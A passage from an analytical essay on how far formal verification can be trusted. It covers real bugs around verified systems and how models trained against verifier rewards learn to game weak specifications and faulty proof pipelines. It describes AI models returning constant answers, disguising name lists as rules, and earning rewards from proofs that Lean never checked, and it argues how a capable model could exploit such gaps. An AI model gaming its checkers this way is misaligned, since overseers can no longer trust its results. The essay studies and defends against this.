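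Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a memory offset, so the offset can't go below −32,768. The model left out this limit, and CompCert produced an offset of −44,432. The proof was valid for the model but not for a real PowerPC. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected the offset, so no wrong program resulted.

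Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages, where most optimizations happen, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. CompCert's middle stages are verified, and about six CPU-years of testing found no bugs in them. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested for which Csmith could not find a program that compiled incorrectly.

This is unusually good evidence for verification, because the verified and unverified compilers faced the same tests. But the remaining difference was small. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 2.8, the newest version at the time, miscompiled about two of them, while LLVM 2.4 had miscompiled 7.5 percent. LLVM's developers had improved it partly by fixing bugs that Csmith found. They have to keep testing because any new optimization can introduce more bugs, whereas a new optimization in CompCert's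 verified part needs a proof before anyone uses it.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system may keep copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even if some servers crash or the network loses messages. Programmers often make mistakes in the protocols that keep them consistent. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems whose protocol implementations had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet used Dafny, while Verdi and Chapar used Coq, which is now called Rocq. The researchers read the code and ran it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail.

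In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, which they call the shim layer, or in the libraries and runtime beneath it. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system or the network. Verdi deleted its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Reversing the order fixes this. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which may lose or repeat messages. When a message was too long to send, the OCaml library that Chapar used left part of it in a buffer, and that part could end up in a later message. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had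 no shim-layer bugs.

One of the eleven bugs was a crash in code generated from verified code. When one of Verdi's servers fell very far behind, a recursive function on another used up the memory reserved for function calls. Verdi's proof didn't model this memory, just as CakeML's source semantics doesn't model running out of memory.

The bugs in the verification tools were potentially worse, because they could make any proof worthless. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in Dafny's report, which gave the number of errors found. If the solver crashed, Dafny reported this in a second message, so the tool missed it and accepted the program, even one that asserted "false". The solver supplied with IronFleet did crash, because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The developers fixed the tool by making it look for the crash message first. Similarly, Dafny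 reported success if a user interrupted it.

IronFleet's specification had a gap too. The program discarded duplicate requests, so a client that resent "add one" because of a network problem would not add two, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and that, as they understood the consistency property they had proved, it didn't require discarding duplicates. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. In Chapar, the faulty specification was a test of a client program whose assertion repeated the condition of the branch it was in, so it could never fail.

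For comparison, the researchers went through a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, three of them in wide use. Of the 555 bugs, 230 were in storage on individual servers, 160 were in management tools, and only 12, about 2 percent, were in the protocols, though every system had at least one protocol bug. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones have far more features and users. Verification seems to prevent protocol bugs, but verifying only the protocols would have left most of the reported bugs in place, though it might have prevented some of the hardest to find.

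### The WPA2 handshake

The WPA2 protocol encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. In 2005, researchers published proof sketches for its handshake, the messages through which a device and a router agree on a key. According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020), password guessing seemed to be the main remaining attack. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens broke the protocol without guessing the password, using what they called a key-reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

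The 2005 model covered agreement on the key but left out installation, the step in which a device starts using it. Installing a key resets a counter that numbers the encrypted messages. The standard allowed a router to repeat a handshake message in case the first copy was lost, but it didn't require the device to check whether it had already installed the key. The device could therefore reinstall the key, reset the counter and use the same number twice.

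Each number must occur only once with a given key, because together they determine a string of secret bits, $s$. To encrypt a message $m$, the device computes $m \oplus s$, which flips each bit of $m$ where $s$ has a 1. If it encrypts two messages with the same $s$, anyone who receives both can compute

$$(m_1 \oplus s) \oplus (m_2 \oplus s) = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

The secret bits cancel, so someone who knows or guesses one message can read the other. The attacker doesn't learn the key, so the attack doesn't contradict the claim that the handshake keeps it secret. In terms of the inclusion rule, the model did not include runs in which a device installs a key twice, so a proof about the model did not cover them.

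Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. Nobody had proved that any of these worked, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new attacks that bypassed both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. Cremers and colleagues then used Tamarin, a protocol prover, to build the first model detailed enough to show the KRACK attacks. The model covers group key distribution and a power-saving mode, both of which affect when devices install keys. It also lets the attacker exploit repeated numbers, whereas protocol models usually treat encryption as perfect.

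Without countermeasures, the model exhibits the attacks. Tamarin proved that, with certain later countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates the two sides. The proof covers the design, which is set out in a standard of more than three thousand pages, so manufacturers can still make mistakes when they implement it.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

lean-zip is the AI-written version of zlib that de Moura cited, whose main theorem covers the round trip of compressing and decompressing a file. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break it by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A Claude agent did the work on a copy without theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect invalid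 uses of memory, and also wrote 48 test files based on past zlib vulnerabilities.

In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code but found two defects elsewhere. One was in the ZIP archive parser, for which no theorems had been proved. The parser read a size from the archive and requested that much memory without comparing it with the actual file size, so a false size could crash the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this comparison.

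The other defect was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store an array, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size but didn't check that the sum fitted in 64 bits. This is the same kind of mistake as in the midpoint function, but here an overflow made the runtime reserve too little memory, so the program could write past the end of it. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then. Version 4.29.1 of Lean (2026), released on April 14, gives an out-of-memory error instead and checks the arithmetic in related code.

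The lack of memory errors is impressive, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to the proof. Five of the six functions that the agent fuzzed read compressed files or archives, and the round-trip theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed. Ordinary Lean code also can't read outside an array, even without theorems about it. The archive parser had no theorems and still had no memory errors of its own. A version of zlib in any memory-safe language might have done equally well in this test. The theorem adds a guarantee that data compressed by lean-zip comes back unchanged, which fuzzing for crashes doesn't test.

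The original C library, zlib, did worse in 2026. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report*, an audit which James (2026) announced on February 17 in *zlib security audit by 7asecurity*, identifies five vulnerabilities, including a buffer overflow, an infinite loop and two leaks of memory contents. In September, OSV's *CVE-2026-85091* (2026) listed another buffer overflow, with a severity of 8.3 out of 10, that affected the release in which zlib's developers had announced the audit. However, both overflows were in code for writing to compressed files, so verifying only the compression algorithm would not have caught them. The comparison also isn't controlled, because zlib has more functions and the auditors used different methods.

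### The dispute over libcrux

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi presents thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic library libcrux and the related hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and the other four were in specifications and proofs that he places inside the verification boundary.

One of the nine bugs had a confirmed effect on users. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux to renew its encryption keys, and on some platforms decryption failed because a routine handled bytes in the wrong order. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter could return to zero when it should have stopped with an error. The library could then repeat a number under the same key, with much the same consequences as in WPA2. Two more bugs made the code that checks ML-DSA signatures depart from the official standard. Cryspen fixed both in March, according to Symbolic Software (2026).

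One of the four errors inside the boundary concerned ML-KEM, which compresses numbers before sending them. To decompress a $d$-bit number $y$, the recipient multiplies it by $3329/2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

For decompression, the F* specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. Someone had apparently copied the number from the line above, where it is correct because compression divides by 3329. For $d = 1$ and $y = 0$, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* says that the two formulas disagree on every input for each size that ML-KEM uses. That is slightly too strong, since for $d = 11$ they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

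The specification of ML-KEM encryption also left out a conversion between two representations of a polynomial, so it added polynomials in different representations. In both cases the Rust code was correct. A third error was a false lemma, which stated that numbers between 0 and 4,095 all fit in a single bit. Its author had copied it from a function that reads one-bit numbers without changing the limit to 12 bits. The last error was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, which made some assumed facts about Intel's AVX2 processor instructions false.

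If code is right and its specification is wrong, trying to prove that they agree should fail and reveal the mistake. This never happened for ML-KEM because F* hadn't fully checked the proofs. The project's build files set F* to accept the relevant modules without checking them, in one case because the module was slow to verify, and no automated build turned full checking on. Cryspen's status table still listed the module with the false lemma as verified for correctness, although a comment at the top of the module's file described it as only lightly checked.

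Cryspen's statement that nobody had found bugs in its verified code comes from *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan argues that a proof covers only the verified modules, and that users also have to trust the compilers, the hax translator, F* and the system libraries. He acknowledges introducing one recent libcrux bug himself, in fallback code that never ran on his test machines. He also notes that libcrux is pre-release and asks people to consult Cryspen before using it.

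The disagreement is partly about what "verified code" means. In the two specification cases the running code was correct, which supports Bhargavan's position. It's also odd to call the ML-KEM errors failures of verified code when F* never finished verifying that code. But Kobeissi counts as verified what Cryspen's own documentation counted as verified, and people who choose a library because it is verified usually have only the documentation to rely on.

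Bhargavan also gives a longer record for HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified F* code and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, they twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified lines, which make up little more than 1 percent of the code. That suggests the proofs prevented many bugs, although the unverified part may also be more prone to bugs because it has to handle differences between computers, while the verified part is mostly mathematics.

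Kobeissi found the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, but he says that Amazon manages them better by documenting assumptions more systematically, running proofs as part of its automated builds and stating the scope more clearly. A copy of Amazon's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists the operations covered and states that only some algorithms are verified, and only for certain platforms. This documentation helps other developers decide what to test, though it doesn't make the unverified code safer.

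### Where the defects were

The table sorts the defects by location. "Translation" includes handwritten models, and "unverified neighbour" means code that works alongside the verified part.

| Location | Defects |
|---|---|
| Specification | Duplicate requests allowed in IronFleet; a client test in Chapar that could not fail; two wrong formulas for ML-KEM in libcrux; two errors in HACL* |
| Translation | No key installation in the WPA2 model; no limit on offsets in CompCert's PowerPC model; wrong multiplication in libcrux's model of AVX2; the semantic gaps in hax that Kobeissi demonstrated |
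| Checker | Crashed or interrupted runs reported as successes by IronFleet's tools; a false lemma in libcrux that F* never checked; the 2026 bugs in Lean's kernel |
| Runtime | Unchecked addition in Lean's memory allocation; exhausted call memory in Verdi; leftover data in the OCaml library that Chapar used |
| Unverified neighbour | Number conversions in CompCert's front end; most of the shim-layer bugs; lean-zip's archive parser; nine vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs |

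We can't calculate a failure rate for verified software from these cases. Researchers choose systems and components where they expect to find bugs, and they seldom publish when they find none. Suppose teams examined 20 verified systems, found serious bugs in five and wrote only about those five. Every published case would involve a serious bug, even though the teams found none in the other 15 systems. The effort also varied, from a weekend for lean-zip to six CPU-years for CompCert, and a longer search usually finds more bugs.

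Even lean-zip's 105,823,818 fuzzing runs don't give a useful error rate. If the runs had been independent random samples, $n$ runs without a memory error in the Lean code would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of one per run is below about $3/n$, which here is about 3 in 100 million. But fuzzers create new inputs by altering old ones, so the runs were not independent. Attackers also don't choose files at random, and they need only one that works.

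The number of defects in each row is misleading too. Unverified neighbours probably contain most of the bugs, especially in large projects. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, 2026) studied how open-source C and Rust projects use two bounded model checkers. Most of the checks covered a large part of the code they targeted, but the share of the whole project they covered fell as projects grew. Bugs in neighbours and runtimes are also the easiest to find, since they make programs crash or return wrong answers. A weak specification causes no such symptoms if the code happens to be right. Neither of the specification bugs that Fonseca's team found made a server misbehave, and fuzzing would not have revealed libcrux's wrong decompression formula, because the program never uses it.

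## What happens when a model is trained against the checker

Most of the defects described so far were accidents that nobody was trying to exploit. But a model trained on a checker's verdicts can learn whatever behavior gets its output accepted, which may include behavior that depends on a gap in the checker or the specification.

Models are usually trained against a checker with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the accepted answers more likely. This training signal is called a verifier reward. Because the checker is automatic, no person has to grade the answers, and a lab can repeat the process hundreds of thousands of times. The algorithm reinforces every accepted answer, whether it does the intended task or passes for some other reason.

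Many labs use a version that compares several answers to the same task. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker accepts one. The average reward is 1/8, so the accepted answer is 7/8 above average and the others are 1/8 below. If the model tries a trick that fools the checker in one attempt out of a hundred, about 8 percent of groups of eight will contain it ($1 - 0.99^8$). When the model can't solve the task honestly, the algorithm reinforces only the answers that use the trick.

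### Specification hacking in Dafny

For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters to write verified Dafny programs. Each task gave the model a programming problem in English, a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise.

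Tan had already blocked the obvious ways to cheat. A program received no reward if its preconditions or postconditions differed from the originals, or if it contained an explicit command to switch off a proof.

On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 2.2 percent to 58.1 percent. It then slipped to 53.9 percent by the end of the run, while the reward on the training tasks continued to rise. The 58.1 percent includes partial credit, so it isn't quite the share of programs that Dafny verified. If $v$ is that share and every other program earned 0.1, then

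$$v + 0.1\,(1 - v) = 0.581,$$

which gives $v = 0.534$. If none of the others earned anything, $v$ would be 0.581. Dafny therefore verified between 53 and 58 percent of the programs.

Tan read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks, which the training software had logged. They had become short and repetitive. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model wrote a program that always returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification described the right answer with a helper function that computes $ab - a - b + 1$, and the model's program just called the helper. Tan calls this specification hacking, meaning that a model earns verifier reward by satisfying a weak or leaky specification without doing the intended task.

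The first example is worse than the second because the Cowbell program gives wrong answers. The farm program gives the right answer for every permitted input, so someone who needed that number could use it. It still harms the training, because the model practises copying instead of solving problems, and it misleads anyone who takes the 58.1 percent as a measure of the model's skill.

Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden command. Neither program did this, so neither counts as a hack. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from hacking, because five tasks are far too few for an estimate.

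Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks from a larger benchmark for difficulty, how faithful the specification was and how much it revealed. Only 1,149 tasks passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 from the original source. When trained on the filtered tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.3 percent to 24.7 percent on held-out tasks, then fell back to 9.7 percent. Tan interprets the lower scores as a sign that the reward had become harder to earn dishonestly. That is plausible, but the filter also removed the easiest tasks, and Tan changed the required answer format. These changes would probably have lowered the scores somewhat even if the model had never hacked the reward.

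In the last experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. By the end of training, it solved 31.1 percent of the held-out tasks. The thesis's abstract describes this as an improvement from 9.7 percent, but that figure comes from a different model with a different reward rule and number of attempts. A better baseline is the 5.4 percent that the same model solved before training. The extra attempts contributed little, as 87 of the 90 successes in the held-out logs came on the first attempt. In the training logs, about half of the runs that began with a failure ended with an empty or nearly empty program.

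### The same model with two checkers

Tan's results don't prove that the weak specifications caused the shortcuts, because there was no matching run with strong specifications. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a puzzle about trains. The model is given descriptions of some trains and told which ones go east, and it has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

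A weak checker tests whether the rule sorts the trains in the puzzle correctly. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which explains nothing. The stricter checker renames every train and car before testing the rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. Partway through training with the weak checker, more answers began to pass it than would have passed the strict one, and this gap kept growing. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the checker differed, this is good evidence that the weak one caused the shortcuts, at least on this type of puzzle.

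Among released models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no training of this kind, never used the shortcut. GPT-5-mini, which had such training, used it 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In some of GPT-5's answers, the list of names was disguised as a general rule, so a person skimming the answers might have missed it.

### Proofs that never reached Lean's kernel

Dafny worked correctly throughout Tan's experiments. In 2025, a model's accepted proofs turned out to rely on a defect in the checking software itself.

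*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents two models that write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for each proof that the checking pipeline accepted. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, taken from a difficult mathematics competition for university students, but the smaller one solved 13 that the larger one had not. The paper attributes this to an unusual technique that was absent from the larger model's proofs, and gives two examples under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

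A day after the release, a user of the Lean community's chat forum pointed out that the two examples didn't seem to prove anything. In the discussion, Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), others worked out what had happened. Both proofs used a command that searches the library for a suitable theorem. If it finds none, it leaves a "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean is supposed to warn the user. Another team's checking server immediately classified one of the examples as incomplete. Users found the same fault in one of DeepSeek's published solutions to MiniF2F, a set of mostly school-level problems.

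Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarised the findings a few days later. DeepSeek had relied on the messages that Lean 4.9.0 printed. In some circumstances, that version didn't report the "sorry", record the theorem or send the proof to the kernel, so the kernel never accepted a false proof. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the defect, possibly without anyone noticing it.

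Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have found no such theorem. Rechecking the results with a separate program, usually the most reliable test, would have missed it. The false theorem was not in the exported results, and the second program would have found nothing wrong with the rest. A pipeline therefore also has to confirm that the kernel checked the theorem it is about to reward.

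Rute emphasised that an AI had found a subtle bug in Lean. Patrick Massot replied that the main fault was in the pipeline, which never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Massot's diagnosis is more useful for training a model, because the reward depends on the whole pipeline. A defect in how the pipeline reads Lean's messages matters as much as a defect in the kernel.

The effect on the headline results was small. The bad MiniF2F proof was in the validation half of the set, so it didn't affect the reported test score of 88.9 percent. One test problem had an incorrect formalization, which the model proved by deriving a contradiction, according to Lean Zulip (2025). The abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2* later gave the larger DeepSeek model's PutnamBench result as 47 problems instead of 49, without explaining the change.

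The smaller model's results held up much worse. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) had it attempt PutnamBench again and listed the axioms each accepted proof relied on. They tried plain sampling, in which the model writes many separate proofs, and a tree search that plans intermediate steps.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems accepted as solved | Relied on a missing proof | Remaining |
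|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, making four times as many attempts raised the number of accepted solutions by five, but the number of genuine ones by only one. Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from two other provers, so training with Lean doesn't always produce them.

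Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, a newer version than the one in which the defect was found. This time Lean did record the theorems, and the list of axioms showed that a proof was missing, but the routine scan for "sorry" still missed it. Updating Lean therefore did not remove the need to list the axioms. They also write that DeepSeek's technical report documents the defect, so the company appears to have withdrawn its first explanation.

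Reinforcement learning probably taught the smaller model this habit. As one forum user observed, a model needs to try the command only once during training to discover that it works. But Ren and colleagues don't report how often the model used the command before reinforcement learning, so this is an inference.

### A checker whose errors are known exactly

Tan and the Lean users found these problems by reading the models' output. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a computer can calculate the true quality of every answer. They trained models with deliberately faulty checkers and recorded both the true score and the checker's score.

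The task is to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the destination of the data, whose values can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can try every combination to find the smallest sets of features that settle a decision. A good explanation cites only the features in one such set.

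Suppose that three features settle a decision and that no other small set does. If $P$ is the share of cited features that matter and $R$ is the share of the three that the explanation cites, its true score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

apart from deductions for excessive length or naming the wrong decision. Citing exactly the three features scores 1. Citing two of them gives $P = 1$ and $R = 2/3$, which scores 0.80. Citing all three plus five irrelevant ones gives $P = 3/8$ and $R = 1$, which scores only 0.55.

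One of the faulty checkers tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It gave full marks to the explanation with eight features, because adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. It gave a lower score to the explanation with two features, although that explanation was better.

The starting model had 4 billion parameters and a true score of 0.731. After training with the exact reward, its score was 0.871, averaged over two runs. After training with the sufficiency checker instead, the checker's score was 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with more features.

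Other faults did little or no harm. To predict which faults would be harmful, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each checker's selection error before training. Given two explanations of different quality, the selection error is the probability that the checker ranks the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. A perfect checker has a selection error of 0, and one that ranks at random has 0.5.

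| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Tests only whether the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Tests only whether the decision is named correctly | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
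| Can't distinguish between certain related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The training algorithm compares answers to the same task, so the order of the scores matters more than their level. If a checker marks every answer down by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. The checker with the outdated policy gave scores that were far too low but ranked the answers almost correctly, and the models trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact reward. Using a language model as a judge also did no harm in the one run that tested it, which ended with a score of 0.865.

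The damage depends on how often training changes the model as well as on the checker's selection error. The checker that looked only at the decision had the worst selection error, but the model almost always named the right decision. As a result, all the answers to a task got the same score in 137 of the 150 training steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply the selection error by the share of steps that changed the model.

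For the same value of this product, lenient checkers, which score answers too high on average, did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones, which score them too low. The proposed explanation is that a lenient checker rewards some bad habit the model can learn, such as padding, so training keeps reinforcing it. A strict checker fails to reward some good answers, which wastes training but doesn't favour any particular bad habit.

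Lenient checkers didn't always do more total damage. The checker that misread 15 percent of features was strict on average, yet it left the model about as bad as the sufficiency checker did. But its scores were around 0.5 or lower during training, which would have warned anyone watching. The sufficiency checker's scores were near perfect while the model got worse, which may matter more in practice than the factor of 2.3.

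In formal verification, accepting an incorrect program because the specification is too weak is a lenient error, and rejecting a correct one because the solver ran out of time is a strict error. If the result carries over, timeouts mostly slow training down, whereas weak specifications train the model to write incorrect programs that pass.

There are good reasons to be cautious about carrying this result over, since explaining access decisions isn't the same as proving theorems. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, because a larger one didn't fit on the available hardware, and a second set of tasks based on 14 real policies was too easy to train on. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, the sufficiency checker did damage in all ten runs, though in three of them the damage was too small to rule out chance. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with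 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Lenient checkers were again worse, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

One of the repeated runs suggests that more capable models could be more vulnerable. Giving a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, more preliminary training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. This is only one comparison between small models.

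### Stricter checks on accepted answers

The simplest countermeasure is to use a better check before rewarding the model. A reply to Rute recommended that labs use the safest available proof checking during training, even though it is slower, because fixing the problem after using up the computing budget is worse. The slowdown may be modest, because a lab can run a fast check on every proof and the slow one only on those that pass.

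For Lean, the slow check could be Comparator, the tool for checking proofs by untrusted authors. Mechanical checks like this would have rejected the false DeepSeek proofs, but not the constant answer or the copied helper in Tan's experiment, because both of those programs did satisfy the original specification.

Helff and colleagues' strict checker did stop a shortcut of that type, because its renaming test checked for something that a real solution has and the shortcut lacks. The test was easy to add once they knew that models were listing names, but a designer who hasn't yet seen the shortcut has to guess what to test for.

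### Removing bad tasks

Filtering specifications, as Tan did, deals with the cause. But the filter was a language model's rating from 0 to 3, and the studies of faithfulness showed that such ratings contain errors. Tan also deliberately left some leakage in and did not measure how much hacking remained after filtering.

Filtering also leaves the model with less to learn from. If each answer to a task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

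$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

The chance that a group contains both passes and failures is over 99 percent for $p = 0.5$ but only about 8 percent for $p = 0.01$. Groups without this mixture contribute almost nothing to training. Weakly specified tasks are easy to pass, so they can provide much of the early progress, and a team that judges its work by the reward curve will be reluctant to remove them.

Some bad problems can be proved bad before training starts. Rute advises DeepSeek to repeat a method from its first prover paper, in which an AI searches a problem set for false statements and for statements whose hypotheses contradict each other. If the AI can prove the negation of a statement, or derive False from the hypotheses alone, the problem should be removed. A Lean proof of the defect is much stronger evidence than a rating, but a problem may still be bad if the search finds nothing.

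For programs, a solver can look for an input $x$ and two different outputs that the specification $\varphi$ accepts:

$$\varphi(x, y) \ \wedge\ \varphi(x, y') \ \wedge\ y \neq y'.$$

In the Cowbell task, 0 and 1 are both acceptable for every valid input, so the solver would flag the task. It would also flag legitimate tasks with several right answers, such as finding any shortest route between two places, and a person would have to review those. It would miss the farm task, whose specification allows exactly one answer. A cruder test catches both of Tan's examples. Before training, it runs the verifier on programs that return a constant or call one of the supplied helpers, and removes every task that these programs pass.

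### Testing the checker before and during training

A lab can also look for exploitable bugs in its checker before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues mention work by Jaideep Ray on doing this by fuzzing. They also cite an audit by Shreshth Rajan, which found that 28.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, accept an incorrect solution. Arunkumar and colleagues' own test uses explanations of known quality to measure selection error without training a model. Applying it to a proof pipeline would require proofs and programs already known to be right or wrong.

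Such tests are small compared with the training that follows. Tan's first run alone called Dafny about 200,000 times, and each call was in effect another test of the specifications, so labs also have to watch what the model does during training. Warning signs were visible in all three cases. Tan's model began writing very short programs, the padded explanations cited more features, and DeepSeek's smaller model solved problems that the larger one couldn't. Ren and colleagues noticed this last sign but mistook it for a skill.

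Planted false statements can serve as an automatic alarm. They are easy to make, since the negation of any proved theorem is false. The training software mixes them in with the real problems, never pays for them, and alerts someone if the checker accepts a proof of one. Suppose DeepSeek had made 1 percent of its problems false. The model would have attempted them about 82 times per round, or 4,100 times in 50 rounds. If it had used a trick that works on any statement in just one attempt out of a thousand, the chance of at least one alarm would have been

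$$1 - 0.999^{4100} \approx 98\%.$$

The alarm works only for faults that let the model prove something false. It would never go off for a specification like the one for Cowbell Packing, because it is true that 0 is not negative.

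## How far a capable model could exploit the gaps

The models that learned to cheat in these studies were mostly small, and their tricks were crude: a constant answer, a list of names, a command that left out the proof. A far more capable model might find gaps that nobody is watching. The worried argument has five premises:

1. Specifications, translators, kernels and runtimes still have gaps.
2. A model can reach at least one gap through the work it submits.
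3. The model finds it.
4. The false result earns a reward, or people start using it, before anyone notices.
5. The habit of exploiting gaps carries over to new checkers.

The first four are enough for a false result to do harm once. The fifth would make the problem general, because repairing the checker would no longer solve it.

### Which gaps will remain

The best objection to the first premise is that developers are closing the gaps, and it's a good objection for kernels. People were getting Lean to accept false proofs well before AI could help them. In a discussion that Rute (2025) opened under the title *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss listed cases going back to September 2023, when Jannis Limperg built a proof of False that the usual list of axioms didn't reveal. Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of such proofs in January 2026,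 according to *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. But a kernel is a fairly small program, and each repair makes the next bug harder to find, so kernel bugs may well run out. Since Lean 4.33.1 (2026), the kernel also re-checks every induction rule it generates, and Lean now comes with verified checkers such as con-leche.

Translating mathematical prose into formal statements means resolving its ambiguities. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't indicate how often a translator goes wrong on the texts people care about. In a practical example from the paper, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which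 describe how fluids flow, can blow up, and supplied a Lean version. The paper reports that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This isn't evidence against the theorem, since a Lean proof of the right statement is valid whatever the written proof contains. But anyone who trusts the written proof because Lean accepted the other one is relying on an argument that Lean never checked.

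Mismatches also occur in the statements themselves. Xena found that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so this wasn't deception, but readers can't assume that a paper's main theorem has been verified just because the paper comes with Lean code.

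Some statements are also too long to check by eye. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to the Xena blog, the file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect its meaning. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the theorem. The author argues that the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

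A successful proof is decent evidence against random mistakes in the definitions, because such mistakes often make a theorem false and so impossible to prove. It is much weaker evidence if the same system writes the definitions and gets a reward for the proof, since the system could also succeed by writing a definition that makes the theorem too easy.

### What a model can reach

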